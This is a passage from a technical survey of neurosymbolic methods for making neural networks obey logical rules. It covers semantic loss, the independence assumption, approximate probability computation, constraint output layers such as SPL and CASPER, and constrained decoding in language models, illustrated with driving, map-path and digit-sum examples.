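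If the concepts are independent, q is the product of the network's confidence in each rounded value, so it shrinks quickly as the number of concepts grows. The table shows how high W must be to rule out a violation when the network is equally confident about every concept.

| Number of concepts | Confidence 0.99 each | Confidence 0.9 each | Confidence 0.6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.271 | 0.784 |
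| 10 | 0.096 | 0.651 | 0.994 |
| 41 | 0.338 | 0.987 | over 0.999999999 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.99997 | over 0.999999999 |

No condition that uses only W and q can be better, because some rules reach the limit exactly. The rule against prescribing three drugs together does so because it forbids only one assignment. If the rule forbids a combination of twenty drugs and the network scores each at 0.6, the probability that the rule holds is 0.99996 and the semantic loss is about 0.00004. Rounding still prescribes all twenty, because that combination, though very unlikely, is more likely than any other.

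Some soft relaxations can reveal the violation. In the driving example, Gödel logic gives the braking rule a truth value of 0.49, which correctly rounds to false because Gödel operations commute with rounding. A designer can also check the rounded assignment against the rules directly, which takes far less computation than calculating W and does not depend on the scores being good probabilities.

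### Driving detectors that see red and green at once

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often ordinary detectors break simple rules about road scenes. It used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which annotators had marked road users and traffic lights with 41 kinds of label, such as "pedestrian", "brake" and "red traffic light". The researchers then wrote 243 rules that all of these annotations obey. Most forbid a pair of labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others require, for example, that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

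Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors on the videos without the rules and rounded their scores at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, reaching 99% at a threshold of 0.9. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives the overall finding as at least 89% rather than more than 90%. A typical prediction broke about two rules, and every detector sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green. More accurate detectors did not necessarily break fewer rules.

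Part of these rates may come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Raising the threshold removes contradictions because fewer labels pass, but it also creates omissions. At a threshold of 0, every label passes and the prediction breaks 214 rules, while at 1, no label passes and the empty prediction breaks two, one of which requires at least one road user or traffic light. No single threshold between these extremes eliminated both kinds of error.

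Adding the rules to the training loss hardly changed this. The researchers tried product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic with weights of 1, 10 and 100. Detection accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of predictions that broke a rule never fell significantly. The heaviest weight never gave the best accuracy. A heavy weight can do harm partly because rules and labels sometimes conflict. The researchers had to drop the rule that nothing moves towards the car and away from it at the same time, because mistaken annotations violated it.

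Correcting the predictions afterwards made them satisfy all 243 rules every time. For each prediction, a solver found the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty, which took a few milliseconds at most. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate. When changes to a detector's least reliable labels instead carried a lower penalty, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The detectors are now old, so their violation rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison used the same detectors throughout and so separates the effect of the loss from that of the correction.

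### Concepts treated as independent

The rule about red and green lights is also the standard example in a dispute over how these systems represent uncertainty. Most neurosymbolic systems that compute probabilities multiply the scores of the separate concepts, as the semantic loss does, which assumes that the concepts are independent given the picture. With this assumption, a network with n concepts needs only n outputs instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments.

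van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that this economy distorts what networks learn. If the network gives "red" a probability r and "green" a probability g, the rule against both holds with probability 1 − rg. Now suppose glare hides which of the two lamps is on, although exactly one must be. The right scores are r = g = 0.5, but multiplying them puts a probability of 0.25 on the impossible case in which both are on. The semantic loss therefore penalises a network whose individual scores are correct. Training can bring the loss to zero only by making the network certain that one particular lamp is off, and nothing in the picture shows which one.

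An implicant is a set of values for some of the concepts that makes a formula true whatever the others are. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general theorem that independent outputs satisfy a rule with probability 1 exactly when the values the network is certain about form an implicant. For the driving system, this means being certain to brake, or being certain that there is neither a red light nor a car in front. The system cannot express "either the light is red and I brake, or the road is clear and I accelerate" without giving some probability to a violation.

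The independence assumption also makes training harder. Take a rule that says exactly one of two lamps is on. If the network predicts each lamp independently, only the probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the rule with certainty, and moving gradually from one to the other means passing through worse predictions. At (0.5, 0.5), the rule holds with a probability of only one half. A network that settles on the wrong solution is therefore unlikely to leave it. Without the independence assumption, the semantic loss is convex in the probabilities of the assignments, so it has no separate minima for the network to get stuck in. However, the loss is not necessarily convex in the network's parameters, which are what training adjusts.

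A common objection is that a system can condition independent outputs on the rule by deleting the assignments it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. With r = g = 0.5, each of the three permitted cases then has a probability of one third. According to the 2024 paper, conditioning does allow many more distributions, but minimising the semantic loss does not lead to them, because the loss rewards outputs that already satisfy the rule before any conditioning.

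Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis. They built the traffic light from handwritten digits, with 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off, and labelled each pair of images by whether it obeyed the rule. Two independent networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly from these labels alone. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, although it could represent any distribution over them. On pairs that obeyed the rule, it gave most of its probability to the same permitted combination whatever the images showed.

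Other researchers trace the bias reported in the 2024 paper to a "truncated" loss that uses only examples in which the rule holds. When they left out the pairs with both lamps on, their own independent networks failed too and always reported that both lamps were off. They add that languages such as DeepProbLog can express dependence through extra variables, so independent basic facts do not limit what a program can represent.

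The criticism of the loss is only partly convincing. The definition published by Xu and colleagues has a single term, for a rule that is supposed to hold. Background rules usually have no counterexamples, since no real picture shows a working traffic light that breaks the rule. A designer who adds such a rule to the training loss therefore uses the supposedly truncated version. But as Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires point out, this loss normally accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data, and the labels can correct the bias.

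van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the digit version of the traffic light is unusually easy. A pair that breaks the rule must consist of two 1s, so those examples reveal what a 1 looks like. They tried a harder task in which the label says only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

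The labels fit both readings equally well, so a well-calibrated network would give each reading a probability of 0.5. A network with independent outputs for each digit cannot do this and still predict the label, because scores of 0.5 for each digit make all four combinations equally likely. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits was 55 percentage points for networks with independent outputs, and 6.6 points for a network with one output per combination, trained with a loss that favours an even spread over the permitted combinations.

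However, the more expressive network did worse on the traffic-light task, identifying 75.7% of the concepts correctly, compared with 99.9% for independent outputs. A network that predicts the digits one after the other, trained with the same loss, fell in between, with 88.8% of concepts correct and a gap of 10.2 points on the harder task. The experiments suggest that independent outputs do little harm when the labels determine every concept, but hide real uncertainty when the labels leave some concepts undetermined. Independent outputs also fail when the picture leaves related concepts uncertain, as when a lorry blocks the view.

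### Predicting concepts in several steps

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that keeps most of the computational advantage of predicting concepts independently. Every concept starts hidden. The network predicts all the hidden concepts independently, the system reveals some of them, and the network predicts the rest again given what has been revealed. For the traffic light in the glare, the system might first reveal "red" as on or off with equal probability. If red is on, the network can give "green" a probability of 0. Over repeated runs, red is on half the time and green the other half, never both. If the system reveals both lamps in the same step, however, both can again be on.

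To make a prediction, the system draws several complete assignments, runs the symbolic program on each and takes the most frequent result. On dashboard pictures, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy for the concepts from 38.9 points for DeepProbLog to 18.9, while the score for predicting the permitted actions fell from 63.7 to 61.7. On a digit-addition task built to be ambiguous, the best version of the system got 28.3% of sums right for unfamiliar combinations of digits, compared with 5.8% for DeepProbLog, but its accuracy on such combinations was close to zero on a second ambiguous task.

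Better-calibrated concepts make a stated probability of compliance more believable, but they do not prevent violations when rules are used only as a training loss. A system with an accurate 90% probability of obeying a rule still breaks it one time in ten. The method needs either a compact representation of the program or an output that splits into separate parts, such as the digits of a sum or the cells of a map.

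### When the exact probability costs too much

Everything so far assumes that the system can compute W exactly. In general, weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. Systems usually handle this by compiling the rules once into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The compiler arranges the formula so that the alternatives in each "or" never overlap and the parts of each "and" share no concepts. The system can then replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, and the time for each picture is proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, though, the circuit is exponentially large. Marra and colleagues warn against concluding that symbolic methods cannot scale, but many systems do approximate W instead.

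Scallop, a neurosymbolic programming language, can keep only the k most probable proofs of each possible result. A proof here is a set of concept values that is enough to derive the result. Suppose a system adds two handwritten digits. The network assigns the first digit probabilities of 0.4 for 0, 0.3 for 1 and 0.3 for 2, and the second digit probabilities of 0.5 for 0, 0.3 for 1 and 0.2 for 2. The sum 2 then has three proofs: 2 + 0 with probability 0.15, 1 + 1 with 0.09, and 0 + 2 with 0.08.

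| Sum | Exact probability | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The most probable sum is 2, but the system answers 0 with k = 1 and 1 with k = 2. With k = 1, it gives the same answer as if it had rounded each digit to its most likely value and then added them, because the best single proof always uses those values. Using k = 1 also harms training. If the correct sum is 2, the system adjusts the network only towards "2 and 0", although the other two pairs account for more than half of that sum's probability.

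If the program does not use "not", leaving out proofs can lower a probability but never raise it, so each entry in the table is at most the exact value. Whether this error is safe depends on whether the program derives violation or compliance. In the driving example used for rounding, a violation has two proofs: a red light while accelerating, with probability 0.281, and a car in front while accelerating, with probability 0.051. The proofs overlap slightly, and the exact probability of a violation is 0.303. With k = 1, the system reports 0.281, which overstates the probability that the rules hold as 0.72 instead of 0.70. If the program derives compliance instead, the best proof is "brake" and the system reports 0.49, which understates that probability and is the safer error.

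A-NeSI replaces the exact calculation with a second neural network. It runs the symbolic program on many simulated inputs and trains this surrogate to predict the probabilities of the results. Later queries are fast, but the surrogate doesn't compute the exact sum and can overestimate or underestimate it. Marra and colleagues note that users have to assess the quality of such an approximation for their own task and data. Van Krieken and colleagues compared several methods on finding the lowest-weight route across a map. A-NeSI found an optimal route 94.6% of the time on 12 × 12 maps but only 17.1% of the time on 30 × 30 maps, compared with 97.4% for their diffusion model. An extra training signal raised A-NeSI to 67.6%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points between runs. These figures measure how often the route was optimal, and a route can be suboptimal without breaking a rule.

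CTSketch, which Seewon Choi and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the program into smaller programs and stores each as a compressed table of inputs and results. Compression discards detail, which can again make the predicted probabilities too high or too low. For example, the table for "the two digits are different" contains a 1 for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Compressing it as far as possible, into the product of one row and one column, can turn all four entries into 0.5. The system then assigns a probability of 0.5 to both impossible and certain results. Compressing less reduces the error, and for this small table, adding one more row and column removes it entirely.

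Some methods put bounds on their own error. ApproxDPNL, described by Marra and colleagues, searches through the assignments and can stop at any time with a certified lower and upper bound on the exact probability. In the addition example, suppose it has examined only 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 2 + 0. The assignments examined so far contribute a probability of 0.15 to the sum being 2 and 0.35 to it being something else, so the exact probability of 2 must lie between 0.15 and 0.65. If the lower bound on W rises above 1 − q, the rounded assignment must satisfy the rules, and the search can stop. An estimate from a surrogate cannot support that conclusion, however accurate it usually is. The time needed to get tight enough bounds depends on the structure of the problem. When there are many concepts with middling scores, W has to be so close to 1 that the search must cover nearly all the assignments.

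## Output layers that make violations impossible

Constraint layers enforce the rules during prediction by changing the network's scores. Designers can add such a layer to an already trained network, or train the network with the layer in place, since gradients can pass through it.

The driving picture had scores of 0.55 for "red light", 0.10 for "car in front", 0.49 for "brake" and 0.51 for "accelerate", so rounding made the car accelerate at a red light. A layer can make this output comply with the rules either by changing the action to "brake" or by changing "red light" to false. Both corrections satisfy the rules, so the layer's design determines which one it makes.

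### Raising and lowering scores

The simplest rules describe class hierarchies. For example, a medical image labelled "stomach" must also carry the label "gastrointestinal system". *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced a layer called C-HMCNN that gives each class the highest score among itself and its subclasses. If the network scores "stomach" at 0.7 and "gastrointestinal system" at 0.4, the layer raises the second score to 0.7. Because a class never scores lower than its subclasses, "stomach" cannot pass a threshold that "gastrointestinal system" fails.

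Training with this layer requires a different loss. Suppose an image shows the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and the network scores "stomach" at 0.3 and the parent class at 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both. Because the parent's output now comes from "stomach", the ordinary loss has a gradient of about −1.9 for "stomach" and 0 for the parent, so training raises the score that should fall and leaves the other unchanged. The problem grows with the depth of the hierarchy. With ten parent classes above a subclass, the ordinary loss lowers a wrong subclass score only if that score is already above 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that a high score for a subclass that the labels mark as absent no longer counts towards its parent's score. In the example, the gradients become about 1.4 for "stomach" and −10 for the parent, so training lowers the "stomach" score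 and raises the parent's.

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), by the same two researchers, and the later layer CCN+ extend the method beyond hierarchies. These layers process the concepts in a fixed order and move each score into the range that the earlier scores allow. In the driving picture, if the detections are processed first, "brake" must score at least as high as both "red light" and "car in front", so it rises from 0.49 to 0.55. "Accelerate" must be the opposite of "brake", so it falls to 0.45. Rounding the scores now gives "red light" and "brake".

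This method uses the operations of Gödel logic, which are the minimum, the maximum and subtraction from 1. Rounding at 0.5 gives the same result whether it is done before or after these operations. The hierarchy rule holds at any threshold, but a rule containing "not" is guaranteed to hold only at 0.5. If a designer lowered the threshold to 0.4 to catch more red lights, "brake" at 0.55 and "accelerate" at 0.45 would both count as true, violating a rule that they cannot both be true.

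### Removing the forbidden assignments

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, work with whole assignments instead of single scores. Their layer, SPL, computes the probability of an assignment y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability that the network gives to the assignment, and c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rules and 0 if it does not. Z is the sum of q · c over all assignments, which is the weighted model count. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For the driving picture, with Z = 0.697, the result is:

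| Assignment | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, no car, accelerate | 0.252 | 0 |
| Red light, no car, brake | 0.243 | 0.348 |
| Clear road, accelerate | 0.207 | 0.297 |
| Clear road, brake | 0.198 | 0.285 |
| Car in front, accelerate | 0.051 | 0 |
| Car in front, brake | 0.049 | 0.070 |

The most probable assignment broke the rules, so the layer gives it probability 0 and the system brakes at the red light. But the margin is small. If the network had scored braking at 0.44 and accelerating at 0.56, the most probable permitted assignment would have been a clear road and "accelerate", and the layer would have satisfied the rules by dropping the red light from its output.

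The guarantee also requires the system to report the most probable assignment as a whole. In the example of three drugs that each score 0.66, renormalisation gives the forbidden combination of all three a probability of 0, but each drug still has a probability of 0.52. Rounding each drug's probability separately would therefore prescribe all three.

SPL represents both q and c as circuits of additions and multiplications. If the two circuits divide up the concepts compatibly, computing the formula takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The circuit for q can also mix several sets of independent scores, which lets the network express dependence between concepts. Finding the most probable assignment exactly requires a property that circuits with such mixtures often lack, so Ahmed and colleagues approximate it by replacing some sums with maxima. The approximation can miss the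 best assignment, but it follows only branches with a probability above zero, so its answer still satisfies the rules.

On the 4 × 4 path task that Xu and colleagues had used to test the semantic loss, SPL predicted only valid paths and got 37.6% of them exactly right, compared with 28.5% for the semantic loss. On 12 × 12 maps from the video game Warcraft II, where the network has to find the lowest-cost route between opposite corners, SPL got 78.2% exactly right and the semantic loss 59.4%. SPL's accuracy on individual tiles was slightly lower, at 96.3% compared with 97.7%. A network can get nearly every tile right and still leave gaps in the route. SPL always produces an unbroken route, but it sometimes chooses a different one from the correct answer and so gets more tiles wrong.

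### Choosing among permitted regions

Many rules concern quantities. Suppose a pump may run at 0 to 10 or 20 to 30 litres a minute, because the rates in between damage it. The permitted values form two separate regions, and layers differ in how they handle the gap.

In *MultiplexNet* (2021), Nicholas Hoernle and colleagues give the network one output branch for each region. They first rewrite the rules in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives that each consist of conditions joined by "and". Each branch then transforms the network's raw numbers to satisfy one alternative. For the pump, one branch could output 10s and the other 20 + 10s, where s is a number between 0 and 1. The network also learns which branch to use, and this choice cannot cause a violation because every branch satisfies the rules. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) compares the output layer to a multiplexer,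 a circuit that selects one of several signals.

The driving rules need only two branches, one for braking and one for accelerating on a clear road. Other rules need far too many branches, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their path-finding tasks would involve trillions.

*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces a Disjunctive Refinement Layer that enforces rules without listing the alternatives. The layer leaves a permitted value alone and moves a forbidden one to the nearest permitted boundary. If the rules forbid pump settings between 10 and 20 litres, for example, it changes an output of 13 to 10 and an output of 17 to 20. Rules can combine any linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

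With several quantities, the layer works through them in order, and it has to avoid choosing early values that leave no permitted value for a later one. One of their examples has three rules:

- x₅ is at least x₁.
- If x₅ is greater than x₂, it is also at least x₃.
- x₅ is never greater than x₄.

Suppose the network outputs 4, 3, 8 and 6 for x₁ to x₄. Then x₅ must be at least 4, which is more than x₂, so it must also be at least 8. But it cannot exceed x₄, which is 6, so no value works. Before the layer is used, a compiler eliminates x₅ from the rules and derives the conditions the other quantities must satisfy: x₁ ≤ x₄, and either x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄. When the layer reaches x₄, it therefore raises the value to 8, which allows x₅ to be 8.

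Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on generators of synthetic tables, such as artificial patient records. Without it, more than half the rows broke a rule in 13 of 25 combinations of generator and dataset, and every row did in five. The layer removed all the violations and also made the data more useful for training other models. But the number of compiled rules can become very large. Moving values to a boundary also distorts their distribution, since every pump speed between 10 and 15 becomes exactly 10.

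*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) applies the principle of SPL to continuous quantities. The layer sets the probability density to zero wherever the rules are broken and rescales the rest. The rescaling factor is an integral over the permitted region, which the layer computes exactly by symbolic integration. If the network assigns equal density to all pump speeds from 0 to 30, the permitted region holds two thirds of the probability, so rescaling raises the density there by half. As with SPL, a prediction taken carelessly from the output can still break the rules. The average of this distribution, for example, is 15 litres, which is forbidden.

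A system can also lose the guarantee by simplifying the rules. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Alam, Uddin and Pasha, 2026) describes its method as having "guaranteed constraint satisfaction" but reports a satisfaction rate of 99.2%. One likely reason is that the method's layer replaces each curved boundary with a straight line before moving the prediction. Suppose the rule is y² ≤ 4 and the network predicts 3. The straight-line version of the rule at that point is 5 + 6(y − 3) ≤ 0, so the layer moves the prediction to about 2.17, which still breaks the original rule because its square is about 4.7.

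### How CASPER changes the scores

CASPER, the layer that Konathala and colleagues presented in November 2026, handles variables with a finite list of options, such as the digit in a Sudoku cell. For each variable, the network gives the options scores that add up to 1, and the system reports the option with the highest score.

For a single variable, a rule lists the permitted options. If the highest-scoring option is permitted, the layer changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the scores, measured by the sum of squared differences, that puts a permitted option on top. In one example, the network scores the colour of a shape known to be yellow, giving yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer averages the scores of yellow and the colour at 0.5, then places yellow above the other by a small margin ε. With ε = 0.01, yellow gets (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405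 and its competitor gets 0.395, while the third colour stays at 0.2.

The general formula first collects every option that scores at least as high as the permitted option t, minus ε. If there are m such options, the new score of t is

(score of t + sum of the m competing scores + mε) / (1 + m)

Each of the m competitors gets this new score minus ε. This shortcut can change the scores of options that an exact solution would leave alone. Suppose three options score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first is permitted. An exact solution would average only the first two, because the result, 0.35, already exceeds 0.3. The shortcut averages all three and gives each about 0.33. Konathala and colleagues use it because it needs no sorting and runs quickly on graphics processors.

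They also prove that, as ε approaches zero, the shortcut and the exact solution both select the permitted option with the highest original score. A much simpler program could therefore make the same decisions, although the calculation still matters for training and for the reported scores. The adjusted scores are also unreliable measures of confidence. The rule raised yellow's score from 0.3 to 0.405, and would have done so for any picture with the same original scores.

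During training, the averaging gives the same gradient to all the options it averages, so the network gets no signal about the difference between the permitted option and its competitors. Konathala and colleagues restore this signal by penalizing the squared distance between the scores before and after the layer.

### Compiling rules so that no choice leads to a dead end

When there are several variables, CASPER handles them in an order the user chooses. For each variable, it finds which options the rules still permit given the values already fixed, then applies the single-variable step. As in the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, a compiler must ensure in advance that an early choice never leaves a later variable without options.

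The compiler writes the rules as signed clauses. A signed clause is a list of alternatives, each stating that a variable takes one of a set of values. Suppose a designer has written two rules:

- The light is green, or the car brakes.
- There is no lorry close behind, or the car accelerates.

To eliminate the action variable, the compiler applies signed resolution, which intersects the sets of values for the shared variable and keeps all the other alternatives. No action is both "brake" and "accelerate", so the intersection is empty and that alternative disappears. The remaining alternatives form a new clause, "the light is green, or there is no lorry close behind". The compiler adds this clause to the rules for the earlier variables and eliminates the next variable in the same way.

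The new clause prevents a dead end, but it also reveals a mistake in the rules. They allow no action when the light is red and a lorry is close behind, although this can easily happen. If the network detects both and the values are set in the order light, lorry, action, the layer keeps the red light, changes "lorry" to "no" and outputs "brake". This output satisfies every rule but is wrong about the lorry.

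The correctness theorem states that the output satisfies the rules for any input, network and variable order as ε approaches zero, provided the rules are finite in number and can all be true together. The proof is by induction. If the values of the first i − 1 variables satisfy their compiled rules, at least one permitted value remains for variable i. The single-variable step always selects a permitted value, so the first i variables also satisfy their rules.

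### Valid paths on Warcraft maps

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER by training networks on 10,000 Warcraft maps and evaluating them on 1,000 others. Moving onto a tile adds between 0.8 (open ground) and 9.2 (water) to a path's total weight. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the opposite corner, and optimal if no valid path has a lower total weight. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

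| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Optimal, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Optimal, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Trained with CASPER, then removed | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER added only for prediction | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER throughout, without the penalty | 100 | 77.5 | 100 | 11.0 |
| CASPER throughout | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |

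On the small maps, the network trained with CASPER produced slightly fewer valid paths than the plain network once the researchers removed the layer, so training with the layer did not teach the network to obey the rules by itself. Nearly all the benefit came from using the layer during prediction, which also raised the share of optimal paths by about 19 percentage points without any retraining. A designer can therefore add the layer to an existing network, but the guarantee is lost if the layer is later removed to save time.

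On the large maps, every path was valid, but only 12.1% were optimal and 40.5% were within 10% of the optimal cost. The layer was probably not the main reason so few paths were optimal. In a related experiment on the large maps, Konathala and colleagues used an exact search to find the best route according to the network's scores, among routes that move only down or right. That route was optimal 6.3% of the time, which suggests that the scores themselves did not identify the lowest-cost route.

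Results on this task are much better when the network predicts only the cost of each tile and a shortest-path algorithm finds the route. The route is then always valid, and the diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues found an optimal one on 97.4% of 30 × 30 maps. Konathala and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because the algorithm, not the network, chooses the route. That is reasonable for a test of constraint layers, but someone who needs good routes would choose one of these methods.

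The comparison with SPL is also hard to interpret. In this test, SPL exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on the small maps. Yet Ahmed and colleagues had run it on maps of that size in 2022, and its output matched the reference path exactly in 78.2% of cases, compared with 73.9% for CASPER. The two teams encoded paths differently, which shows that the encoding can determine whether a layer runs at all. It also means the figures can't establish which layer is more accurate.

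### The cost of compiling

CASPER's compilation time can grow exponentially with the conflict width w, in proportion to (r + n) · k^(w+1), where r is the number of rules, n the number of variables and k the largest number of options. The conflict width is roughly the largest number of earlier variables that the compiler has to consider together when it eliminates one variable. No compiler can run in polynomial time for every set of rules unless P = NP, because the compiler also determines whether the rules can all be true together.

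Users can sometimes reduce the width by stating the problem differently. If each rule connects neighbouring tiles of a map, the width grows with the map's size. Konathala and colleagues instead used one variable for each step of a walk, so that each rule connects only one step with the next and the width is 1. But a walk may cross itself, so a separate program removes the loops afterwards. Even with this encoding, compiling the rules for the 30 × 30 maps took 32 hours at first. Removing tiles that the walk could not occupy at a given step cut this to 16 minutes.

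Sudoku has no such convenient form. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, which have 9²⁰ (about 10¹⁹) possible combinations of values. Konathala and colleagues therefore enforced the rule against duplicates separately for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The theorem covers each group on its own, but changing a cell to repair its column can put a duplicate in its row, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the whole board satisfies the rules. CASPER got a third of boards wrong, and since a proper Sudoku has only one solution, each of those boards must contain a duplicate or contradict one of the given digits.

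### Order, ties and rounding errors

The theorem holds for any order of the variables, but the order can change the output. In the driving picture, if the layer fixes the detections first, it keeps "red light" as true and the car has to brake. If the layer fixes the action first, it chooses "accelerate" by 0.51 to 0.49 and then has to set "red light" to false. The output is then a clear road and an accelerating car, which satisfies both rules. Designers should therefore put detections before actions, or treat the detections as fixed inputs. The second option works only if the rules permit at least one action in every situation the network can report, and the pair of rules about red lights and lorries does not meet that condition.

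A fixed order can also produce unnecessarily large corrections. Suppose a rule requires a closed road to have no vehicles on it, and the network assigns a score of 0.51 to "closed" and 0.9 to each of five vehicles. If "closed" comes first, the layer keeps it and deletes all five vehicles, although changing "closed" alone would have satisfied the rule. A solver that searches for the smallest overall correction avoids this.

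*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) tested this difference on artificial tasks whose rules could be made harder or easier. Correcting predictions with an exact solver gave better results than using layers that rely on a differentiable approximation of the correction. On tasks with true-or-false outputs, the most accurate method was a network that predicted the values in sequence without access to the rules. It learned them from the data and almost never broke one. This result weakens the case for constraint layers as a way to improve accuracy, but the network doesn't replace their guarantee, because it may still break the rules on unfamiliar inputs.

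There can be more than one smallest correction. One rule in the same work forbids the values (1, 0, 0) for three concepts but permits (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each of which differs from the forbidden assignment by one value. If the network's scores don't favour one of them, the system chooses by an arbitrary convention. Ties can also cause violations. If CCN+ leaves both "brake" and "accelerate" at exactly 0.5 and the system treats 0.5 as true, the car brakes and accelerates at the same time.

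CASPER's margin ε prevents ties in exact arithmetic, but rounding can reintroduce them. Konathala and colleagues used ε = 0.001 for the maps. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, neighbouring values near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so a permitted option and its forbidden competitor could end up with the same score. The simplest remedy is to report the option the layer selected instead of looking for the highest score again. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer has a similar limitation with strict inequalities, because it treats "greater than 0" as "at least ε", and ε has to suit the computer's precision.

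### Valid but wrong answers

A layer can make every output valid while most remain wrong. Konathala and colleagues showed this with sums of handwritten digits. The network predicts each digit and the total, and the rule requires the digits to add up to that total. The table shows the results of adding CASPER to a trained network.

| Number of digits | Consistent without the layer | Consistent with the layer | Total correct without the layer | Total correct with the layer |
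|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3% | 100% | 4.3% | 84.0% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| 256 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.8% | 7.8% |

The rule helped a great deal with 16 digits, because the network read about 99% of the digits correctly but was poor at predicting the total. With 256 digits, the network almost always misread a few, and the layer enforced a total consistent with the misreadings. With 1,024 digits and training that included the layer, only 2.4% of the totals were correct.

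The same pattern appears on real datasets. Ahmed and colleagues compared SPL with C-HMCNN on twelve hierarchical classification tasks, and every prediction from both layers was consistent with the hierarchy. SPL predicted the full label set correctly more often than C-HMCNN on eleven of the tasks. But on the eight gene-function tasks, neither layer got more than 8% of the label sets completely right.

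Enforcement can make errors harder to notice. If a system without an output layer reports both "red light" and "accelerate", an engineer can see that something has gone wrong. The layer removes that warning sign, and Konathala and colleagues caution that errors which comply with the rules may go unnoticed. They add that the layer enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one.

A designer can preserve some of the warning by recording how far the layer moved the scores. Alam and colleagues adjust the system's stated uncertainty by adding the square of this distance, multiplied by a constant, to the variance of the prediction. This helps only when the network's original output broke a rule. If fog hides a red light and the network predicts a clear road, the original output already complies, so the layer makes no correction and gives no warning.

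### Constrained decoding in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. Constrained decoding applies the principle of a constraint layer to every step. A program tracks which tokens can still lead to an answer in the required format, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. Developers use it to make models produce valid computer code or correctly structured data. It guarantees the format if the program tracks the format correctly and the model finishes its answer within the length limit, since an answer cut off before its last closing bracket is invalid.

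Constrained decoding can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose a driving assistant may answer only "Stop now" or "Go ahead". The model starts with "Go" with probability 0.9, but mostly because it would continue with "Go only when the light turns green". After "Go", the word "ahead" has probability 0.01. The model starts with "Stop" with probability 0.1, and "now" follows with probability 0.9. A decoder that only blocks disallowed words at each step will therefore output "Go ahead" 90% of the time, even though the unconstrained model is ten times as likely to produce "Stop now" (0.09 versus 0.009).

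| Answer | Model's own probability | Rescaled over whole answers | Constrained one word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| Stop now | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Both "Go" and "Stop" can begin a permitted answer, so the program leaves their probabilities unchanged. Once the model has written "Go", the program forces "ahead". The assistant therefore outputs "Go ahead" 90% of the time, although the model assigns "Stop now" ten times the probability of "Go ahead".

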